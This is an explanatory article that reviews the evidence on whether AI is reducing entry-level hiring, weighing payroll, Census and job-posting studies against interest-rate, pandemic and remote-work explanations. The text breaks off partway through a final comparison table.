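# Whether AI reduces entry-level jobs and the learning that happens in them

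## What is claimed and how it is measured

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience. Employers have long used these jobs for the simpler parts of skilled work. A junior programmer fixes small bugs, for example, and a first-year lawyer reads through documents before a trial. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce prose and computer code. Within a few years, such programs could do a good deal of this entry-level work. Over the same years, employment fell among young Americans in the occupations AI can most affect, but not among experienced workers in those occupations. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI explains and about what happens to a profession that stops training beginners.

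### Three claims

Public argument tends to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning occupations in which AI could speed up many of the tasks.
2. AI is the cause.
3. Losing junior work will leave too few experts later.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes the claim about entry-level jobs using US payroll records. Asher Bantock, head of research at the venture capital firm SignalFire, sees "convincing evidence" that AI is a significant reason for the decline in entry-level technology jobs, according to *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies* (Shibu, 2025). In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Aneesh Raman of the networking site LinkedIn voices the worry about future experts, warning that AI is breaking "the bottom rungs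 of the career ladder".

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, includes the payroll finding in its review of the research but still considers it premature to say that AI is harming particular groups of workers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, says the link between AI and the decline in junior hiring "is not yet established", according to UNLEASH's *Remote work, not AI, is the biggest early career threat* (2026). People can also worry about a future shortage of experts without blaming AI. Dwain Young, a director at the consultancy Protiviti, fears a "hollowing out of the pipeline" because beginners who work from home become less visible. A firm could also hire as many juniors as ever but give AI the tasks they used to practise on, which would lead to a shortage of experts without any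 fall in employment.

### The forecast of 2025 and what executives say now

The dispute became public in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He was thinking mainly of technology, finance, law and consulting. Axios suggested that firms might notice the savings, stop opening new positions, stop refilling old ones, and only then replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out work on their own. In that sequence beginners would suffer first, because they need openings to get hired.

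Amodei was extrapolating from what AI models could do and how fast they were improving, and he had no count of lost jobs. That August, the Stanford economists published the first version of their study, which used payroll data. The journalist Derek Thompson, who had followed the question for months, then wrote that he was thinking about changing his mind again (Thompson, *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*).

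Amodei has since shifted his emphasis more than once, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In January 2026 he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In a more pessimistic June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite every effort to prevent it, and explained that he had given his warnings so that governments and firms could prepare. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) acknowledges that the company "cannot say how much" displacement to expect. By September Anthropic was describing three levels of disruption instead of a single forecast, and one possibility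 was the loss of one in five white-collar jobs in four years, according to Jassem (2026) in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, retreated further, telling a conference in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong"; he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026)). He said he had underrated how much people want to deal with other people. But in October he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would entirely take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect (Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). The two statements are compatible, because in May he was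 conceding an error about the past few years and in October he was predicting the eventual outcome.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the story of AI destroying jobs is backwards because it confuses tasks with jobs. 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) attributes Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's change in tone partly to planned stock market listings and public hostility. All three men sell AI or the chips it runs on. Critics had suspected that the original warnings were hype, so either message could have a commercial motive, and that motive does little to show which message is right.

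Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had so far caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg reports that he also found no relative worsening among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, although he did see softer hiring of young people in highly exposed roles. His comparison misses unemployed graduates who have never had a job, because US statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. The figures are hard to reconcile with the fast end of Amodei's forecast, but they cannot rule out the slow end, which runs to 2030. Some people who do not run AI companies also forecast substantial job losses. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, considers it likely that 10% of jobs will disappear within a decade, according to Guggenheim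 (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

### The exposure score

To look for an effect of AI, economists first need to know which occupations it could affect. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, devised a widely used score for the purpose. They started from O\*NET, a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately the language model GPT-4, then judged whether AI could cut the time a piece of work takes by at least half without making the result worse. Each task received one of three labels:

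- E1, if a language model alone could save that much time;
- E2, if a language model could do so only with extra software built on top of it;
- E0, if neither would.

An E1 task counts fully and an E2 task counts half, because somebody must first invest in the additional software. An E0 task counts nothing. The score is then

exposure = (share of tasks labelled E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks labelled E2).

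An occupation with ten tasks, of which four are E1, four are E2 and two are E0, scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The score would be 0.4 if the E2 tasks were left out and 0.8 if they counted fully, so it depends considerably on the choice to count them as half. Eloundou and colleagues also give the tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplementary ones. If the four E1 tasks in the example were core and the other six supplementary, the score would rise to 10/14, or about 0.71.

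The average occupation scored 0.30 from human raters and 0.34 from GPT-4, so 0.6 is high. High scores are most common in occupations that require a degree and rare in those that need little preparation, so the entry-level jobs at issue are mostly graduates' first jobs. Researchers usually rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups, called exposure quintiles, to compare the most exposed occupations with the least exposed.

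The labels are rough. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about 66% of the time on the version of the score that gives E2 tasks half weight. The raters knew language models well but knew little about many of the occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues themselves remark that it is odd that barbers came out with reasonably high exposure. The raters also had the models of early 2023 in mind, and AI can now do much that it could not do then.

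Even a perfect exposure score would measure only what AI could technically do, not whether anyone uses it for the work. Brookings notes that some clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use. It also cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of firms used AI in any capacity. The score also doesn't distinguish tasks in which AI helps a worker from tasks in which it replaces one. For example, a programmer who writes code twice as fast with AI can have the same exposure as one whose employer no longer needs the code written by hand.

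When AI saves labour, employment depends on how much more of the product people want once it is cheaper. Suppose ten junior lawyers draft 1,000 contracts a year and AI halves the time each contract takes. Five lawyers can now do the same work. If lower prices bring in 2,000 contracts, the firm needs all ten again, and at 3,000 it needs fifteen. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Huang relies on this reasoning when he says that the number of software engineers has grown by about 10% in a year and the number of radiologists by about 20% over several years, even as AI does more of the coding and scan reading. He credits long backlogs of unmet demand. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), adds that firms must spend the savings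 on expansion for this to happen. If demand is fixed or the owner prefers to cut costs, jobs disappear. Amodei suspects that AI will advance too quickly for such adjustments to keep up.

The additional demand creates work for the people who do the tasks that AI does not do. If those tasks are mostly checking and judgement, an occupation can grow while the number of entry-level jobs in it falls.

### Four ways to count junior jobs

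No statistic counts entry-level jobs directly, so studies use workers aged 22 to 25, junior job titles, or advertisements that require little experience as a stand-in. They then measure one of four things. Headcount is the number of people employed at a given time. Hires are the people who start work during a period. Job postings are advertisements, which show an intention to hire, though each may lead to several hires or none. The junior share of hires is the proportion of hires who are beginners.

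These measures can move in different directions at the same firm. In the invented example below, fewer juniors leave in 2024 than in 2022, more of the firm's recruits are former interns hired without advertising, and the firm cuts senior hiring the most.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior headcount | 100 | 100 | none |
| Juniors who leave | 40 | 30 | down 25% |
| Junior hires | 40 | 30 | down 25% |
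| Junior job postings | 50 | 20 | down 60% |
| Senior hires | 60 | 20 | down 67% |
| Junior share of hires | 40% | 60% | up 20 percentage points |

A researcher using job postings would report a collapse in entry-level jobs, while one using the junior share would report a boom. Headcounts by age can fall even if firms dismiss no one, because workers leave the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26. If firms just stop hiring, the group shrinks within a few years.

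Percentages cause more confusion. Shibu reports from SignalFire's data that new graduates made up 30% of hires at startups in 2019 and under 6% in 2024. That is a fall of more than 24 percentage points, or more than 80% in relative terms. For large technology companies, Shibu reports that graduates made up 7% of hires in 2024. Shibu also applies a 25% drop since 2023 to both graduate hiring and graduates' share of hires, which are different quantities.

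Job postings can even show the opposite trend. Researchers at the University of Maryland and the data firm LinkUp, whose figures 新智元 reproduces, found that jobs for new graduates rose from 11.7% of US postings at the end of 2022 to 12.6% at the end of 2025. This does not contradict the payroll records, since the postings cover the whole economy and a share can rise while the total falls. But a claim that "entry-level hiring is down" needs to specify the measure and the occupations.

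The payroll study's main figure, the employment gap, also needs careful reading because it is relative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as that of their less exposed peers. If both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. If the less exposed group grew to 124 instead, the same gap would leave the exposed group at about 100, with no fall in employment.

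### Why beginners, and why the cause is hard to find

One explanation for why AI might hurt young workers in particular depends on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge, such as the deadline for filing an appeal, can be written down and taught from books or procedures. Tacit knowledge, such as a lawyer's sense of which clause the other side will fight over, is hard to write down and comes from practice beside experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the Stanford economists' suggestion that AI replaces the "book-learning that forms the core of formal education" more readily than the tricks that accumulate with experience. New graduates have plenty of book-learning but little tacit knowledge. If the suggestion is right, the worry about future experts is more serious, because the knowledge that protects senior workers is the kind they picked up as juniors.

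The suggestion plausibly explains how AI could have caused the decline. To show that AI did cause it, researchers have to rule out confounders, which are other causes that affect the same jobs at the same time. Remote work may be one, because programmers can easily work from home and are also highly exposed to AI. If managers hire fewer beginners because they find it hard to train them over video calls, junior programming jobs will decline in a way that looks like an effect of AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of the London School of Economics found working from home "a better predictor" of the relative decline in early-career hiring, UNLEASH reports.

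Researchers can also check for a pre-trend, a difference between the compared groups that was already developing before the supposed cause arrived. Brookings cites a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations than in others, starting in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started that decline, though it may have deepened it later.

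## The case that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers with more than 26 million staff in total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They used only these firms so that ADP gaining or losing a customer would not look like a change in employment. The records give each worker's year of birth and usually a job title, so the researchers could count the 22-to-25-year-olds in each AI-exposure quintile every month. Household surveys reach too few people of that age in any one occupation to do this precisely.

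About 30% of the records lack a job title. The economists fill in the occupation from the same person's earlier or later entries where they can, which makes the measured decline larger. By June 2026, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile was 88% of its November 2022 level with the gaps filled and 92% without. Employment of workers the same age in the least exposed quintiles grew either way.

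### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, which include warehouse labourers and home health aides.

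Brynjolfsson and colleagues have estimated a larger relative decline in each version of their study, but they also changed how they measure it. The estimate was 13% in the August 2025 version, according to HR Dive, then 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026. On the current measure, the decline was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, rather than the 6 points found by comparing the first and latest published estimates.

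The 13% and 16% figures came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. If a bank cuts all its jobs by a tenth because business is bad, the regression counts only the exposed jobs lost beyond that tenth. The 19% figure isn't adjusted this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer it because it needs no modelling choices, but the evidence from within firms has also weakened. In August 2025 they estimated a fall of 11.7 log points (roughly 11%) for young workers in the most exposed quintile. With the same sample rules, the updated data show a fall of 5.3 log points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated fall for the second most exposed quintile grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. With looser rules about which firms to include, both falls are statistically significant, at 6.8 log points in the most exposed quintile and 11.3 in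 the second. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs therefore still seems to fall relative to less exposed jobs in the same firm, but by less than 19%.

### The other facts in the payroll records

The gap and its steady widening are two of the six facts the study reports. A third is that AI has caused no visible job loss across the economy as a whole.

| Group in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
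|---|---|
| All workers | up 6% |
| All ages, most exposed quintile | up 4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | down 2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | down 11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | up 10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed quintiles | up about 10% |

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their employment can fall without changing the total much. The last row matters most to the argument because a drop in demand for what exposed occupations produce should also have hurt workers in their forties in those occupations.

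Young workers fell behind in employment because firms hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears. Both have become less common at every age since 2022. A wave of AI layoffs would have raised separations among young workers in the most exposed quintile, but these fell at least as much as in the least exposed quintile. The difference between the two groups came from hiring, which fits Axios's 2025 description of firms that stop opening and refilling positions before they replace anyone.

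The most telling of the six facts is that greater use of AI for automation went with a decline in young workers' employment, while greater complementary use did not. Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. It counts use as automation when the user hands the task over, and as complementary when the user works through it with the model, for instance to learn something or check a draft. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use and on overall use at once. For each standard deviation of automation (the typical distance of an occupation from the average), employment fell by about 10% among 22-to-25-year-olds and 3.6% among 26-to-30-year-olds, with a change close to zero above age 50. Complementary use went with a gain of about 2.4% at ages 41 to 49. With more recent releases of the index, the decline for the youngest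 group is 8.4%.

High interest rates or a general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the measure covers only the users of one company's product, and Claude itself did the classifying. The tasks people give a chatbot may also be the ones that firms find easiest to standardise or send abroad. A cruder comparison between states gives a similar result. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and it fell least in the states with the least use. However, those states also differ in many other ways.

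The sixth fact is that pay has barely responded. Base pay followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and young recruits' starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. A fall in demand for young workers would ordinarily push their wages down. The economists suggest that employers may be slow to change pay. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations.

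Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested their explanation for why young workers suffer most, that AI replaces codified knowledge but makes tacit knowledge more valuable. They had an OpenAI model read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate from 1 to 10 how much each job relies on each kind of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for older workers holds after controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation. The result for young workers does not, because the occupations that rely on codified knowledge are largely the ones that employ many graduates, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker for young workers.

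The economists have also become more careful about the cause. In August 2025 they wrote that the AI revolution was beginning to have a "significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers (quoted in HR Dive). A year later, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They still think AI may play a meaningful role, since the gap persists in their tests for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys.

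### Hiring at technology companies

The venture capital firm SignalFire reports much larger declines. Its figures are easy to mix up because some are shares of all hires, others are changes in the number of people hired, and the companies differ between reports. The table separates them, using SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) and *State of Talent Report* (2026).

| Report | Companies | New graduates as a share of hires | Change in the number of entry-level hires |
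|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 largest technology companies by market value | 7% | down 25% since 2023, over 50% since 2019 |
| 2025 | Startups up to their third main funding round (Series C) | under 6% | down 11% since 2023, over 30% since 2019 |
| 2026 | 12 named companies, among them Alphabet, Amazon, Netflix and Stripe | not given | down about 65% since 2019 |
| 2026 | Startups up to their second main round (Series B) | not given | down about 76% since 2019 |

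Shibu seems to have misread the second row when stating that graduates made up 30% of startup hires in 2019. The 30% in that row is the fall in the number of graduates hired. If both figures were right, startups would have had to hire about three and a half times as many people in 2024 as in 2019. We also can't conclude from these reports that graduate hiring at startups fell from 30% below its 2019 level to 76% below it in a single year, because the later report covers younger startups.

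At the 12 large companies in SignalFire's 2026 report, hiring of engineers was only 11% below its 2019 level, while hiring overall was down 25% and hiring of designers 48%. At early-stage startups, engineering hiring had risen by 7%. SignalFire argues that AI coding tools make experienced engineers more valuable, while the large companies have automated the routine debugging and testing on which new engineers used to spend their first 12 to 18 months. That would explain how engineering hiring could hold up while entry-level hiring fell by about two thirds. But SignalFire also points out that years of slow growth have left more experienced candidates per opening than at any time in a decade, which gives companies less reason to hire beginners, with or without AI.

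SignalFire's data don't show which of these explanations is right. They compare hiring now with hiring in 2019, with no comparison group of similar companies that didn't adopt AI, and there was a pandemic, a hiring boom and a crash in between. In 2025 SignalFire thought that "the bigger driver" might be the end of cheap money. The firm also invests in AI companies, and it builds its figures from online profiles like those on LinkedIn, which people write themselves and often update late. The reports are useful as a sign of how steeply hiring has fallen in one industry.

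### Government records of hires

Large technology companies are not typical employers, and ADP's clients may not be either. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper that the US Census Bureau released in May 2026, uses government records that link workers to their employers. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker ranked industries within each state by their exposure to AI. After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Most sectors showed some version of this pattern.

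Here too the main cause was a drop in hires, and it came at once. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but mostly because the workforce was smaller. A firm that hired 20 beginners a year for a junior staff of 100 had a hiring rate of 20%. If it shrinks the staff to 80 and hires 16, the rate is 20% again, though it hires four fewer beginners a year.

Tucker compared young workers with older ones in the same industries and found signs that relative trends in employment, hiring and separations had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release. The paper discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. But the number of young people hired to replace workers who left dropped abruptly, relative to older workers, when ChatGPT was released. A slow change in working habits would not easily explain so sudden a drop.

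Tucker also estimated that unexpected changes in Federal Reserve policy up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025. Applied to the 12%, that would be at most 3 percentage points. These changes do not explain the rapid fall in hires. *You're (not) Hired* supports the payroll study on the direction of the change, its rough size and the importance of hiring. It shares the limitation that exposure measures what AI could do, and an exposed industry such as banking also employs guards and cleaners.

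### Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

To get closer to establishing a cause, researchers need to know which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, estimate this from job advertisements. The paper's latest version, dated May 2026, combines LinkedIn profiles with nearly 200 million advertisements from 281,111 American firms. They searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out those seeking somebody to build generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) into the firm's work. They count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. Only 10,433 firms, or 3.7%, qualify, but they are large and account for about 16% of employment in the data.

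The two economists then compared how junior employment changed at adopters and at other firms. If it fell by 12% at adopters and by 3% elsewhere, to take invented numbers, the method would attribute the difference of about 9% to whatever distinguishes adopters from other firms. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends in the two groups. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment kept rising as before. The economists also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, and again found a difference of about 9%.

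Hosseini and Lichtinger also tracked junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first such advertisement. Adopters and other firms showed no significant difference in the eight quarters before that date. Junior employment at adopters began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is the strongest evidence in the study because adoption dates are spread over several years, and a single shock, such as the 2022 interest rate rises, would not produce declines timed to each firm's adoption.

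Reduced hiring again accounts for the decline. After 2022, adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison implies they otherwise would have, and about 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% cut in hiring, measured against a mean of about five junior hires a quarter, but that mean appears to cover all the firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. By the study's averages, adopters hired about 30 people a quarter and roughly half were junior, so four fewer is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. That also fits better with a 9% fall in employment. ProMarket describes a similar pattern in Sweden, where firms that cut jobs generally let go of their most recent hires first. Among 22-to-25-year-olds at employers with high AI exposure, the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the fall in hires.

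Two further results suggest that the work itself is changing. Within firms that adopted AI, junior employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to occupations with little exposure between late 2022 and early 2025, while senior employment in the same highly exposed occupations kept rising. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' ads for junior jobs, but not in their ads for senior jobs. The second result comes from a sample of 1,000 firms and is only marginally significant for juniors alone.

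Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that could affect junior hiring. About a quarter are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and they employ far more people in exposed occupations. To test whether adopters are unusually sensitive to interest rates, Hosseini and Lichtinger examined how they responded to surprise rate changes between 2015 and 2021, and found no sign that they cut junior jobs more than other firms did. This test cannot rule out every other cause, since a firm may decide to adopt AI and reduce its staff at the same time. The study's method also misses employees who use AI without a formal project, which would tend to make the estimates too small. And because it compares firms with one another, it does not measure the loss of junior jobs across the whole economy. A graduate rejected by an adopter may find a job at a firm that has not adopted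 AI.

The decline began earlier than automation can easily explain. Junior employment at adopters turned down in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and hires in Tucker's records fell just as soon. Hardly any firm could have automated its junior work by then, and many of the adopters had not yet placed their first AI advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers were acting on expectations about AI, though they cannot test this directly. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors in two years can avoid layoffs later by hiring fewer now, and mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. If this explanation is right, some of the missing jobs disappeared because of what managers expected AI to do, and those jobs could come back if the expectations prove wrong.

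## The case that other causes explain much of the decline

Managers' expectations of AI may help explain why junior hiring fell in early 2023, but they don't explain why employers were already advertising fewer jobs in AI-exposed occupations in spring 2022. The dispute is over how much of the later decline had the same causes as the 2022 drop.

### Interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the decline to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Using more than 238 million US job postings from the data firm Lightcast, they found that postings in the quintile of jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then dropped sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate rises in four decades that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical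 services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to interest rates.

They add that in the first version of the payroll study, nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and it released the corporate version with data protection in August. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the decline being blamed on something else. But economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that the relative decline in postings began before ChatGPT.

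Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find the same early start in unemployment insurance records. They estimate that workers in the most exposed occupations became increasingly likely to be claiming benefits from early 2022, and that this likelihood levelled off after ChatGPT's release. A regression that ignores interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after the release, but the effect disappears when the regression allows exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate. Rates were high for much of the time that AI was spreading, which weakens this test because the two effects are hard to separate. The records also sort workers into only 22 broad occupations and omit graduates who have never had a job.

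Frank and colleagues studied graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, and again the shortfall began before ChatGPT. They also got fewer of the better-paid jobs, whether or not AI could do much of the work. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund the study, and one of its five authors works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles. Three of the five are affiliated with the same Stanford laboratory as Brynjolfsson.

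*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests the interest-rate explanation by comparing employment growth across occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed quintile. Controlling for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates barely changed the gap, to 17.8 points. The paper also finds that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI.

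The sensitivity figures come from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and two co-authors, which the Google economists cite in support of the opposite view. The study used rate changes from before 2020, which mostly affected the production of goods, and did not separate young workers from old. It may therefore be a poor guide to how higher interest rates affected software firms in 2022. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which leaves most of it unexplained.

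Brynjolfsson and the other Stanford economists accept that the decline before 2024 was at least partly due to other causes. In their within-firm estimates, the relative decline among the most exposed young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024. A decline that starts then is easier to attribute to AI than an earlier one, since companies had usable tools by that point. But these within-firm estimates weakened in the latest data.

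### Ageing and the pandemic boom

A hiring slowdown that treats all ages alike can still look like an attack on the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire nobody for a year and dismiss nobody. Suppose there are 100 workers at each age:

| Age group | Before the freeze | Leave the group by ageing | Enter the group by ageing | One year later |
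|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 26–30 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

If employers hire 100 people aged 22 each year and keep them, they have 400 workers aged 22 to 25. A one-year hiring freeze shrinks that group by 25%, to 300, while the next age group stays the same size. If employers then went back to hiring 100 people a year, the total would stay at 300 until the missing year group passed 25, four years later. A freeze in 2022 could therefore still depress the figures in 2026, but the gap would not grow every year unless hiring kept falling.

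The effect should also be stronger in exposed occupations. Many of them require a degree, so few people enter them before 22, while a warehouse employs many 21-year-olds who will soon age into the group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the figures for that age group are more volatile. They also find no meaningful change in how quickly workers age out of the group. Their reply does not settle whether firms turned away from juniors in particular. In Lightcast's data, postings for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and the junior ones stabilised sooner.

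Part of the early fall was also the end of a boom. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. Their employment relative to the least exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by about November 2022, brought it back to its old level. The end of the boom cannot explain the other 17 points, which took it well below that level. But the earlier rise shows that the two groups can respond very differently to shocks unrelated to ChatGPT.

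### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) most directly challenges the view that AI is the main cause of the decline. It uses data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of hires began falling in late 2022 and dropped to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

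Remote work could cause such a fall because a beginner is partly an investment. In the two economists' model, the value of a junior to a firm is

V(junior) = [m − w + λ × V(senior)] / (r + λ + δ),

where m is what the junior produces each year, less the value of the senior time spent on supervision, w is the wage, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate the firm uses to discount future gains, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, m − w is $5,000, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.20. The junior is then worth $60,000. If juniors learn more slowly at home and λ drops to 0.15, the value falls to $50,000. If supervising them by video call also costs the firm another $4,000 a year, it falls to $40,000. Firms would shift their hiring towards people who already know the work.

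Direct evidence for this mechanism comes from one large American company. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, which found that engineers there who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback. The three economists report in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) that the company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. When they reopened, it returned to younger recruits, except on teams spread across several places, where it continued to prefer experience. High interest rates or AI would presumably have affected hiring on both kinds of team.

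Emanuel and her co-authors also estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. The rise was concentrated in occupations that people can do from home, such as software engineering. In occupations that they can't, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to that of older graduates in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The 64% figure is a back-of-the-envelope calculation that attributes to remote work any other problems specific to the occupations people can do from home, including the end of the technology hiring boom. The pattern does persist when the economists hold AI exposure constant. Harrington told Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) that the story could change over the next few years as AI develops.

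The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall on mostly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers offered remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When a regression includes both measures, the estimates depend on occupations that score high on one and low on the other. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, are exposed to AI but have to be on site, while family therapists can work by video and are less exposed.

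Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. The table gives the change in the junior share of hires, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

| Study and period | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included | AI alone | AI, with remote work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, 2023–2025 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
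| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

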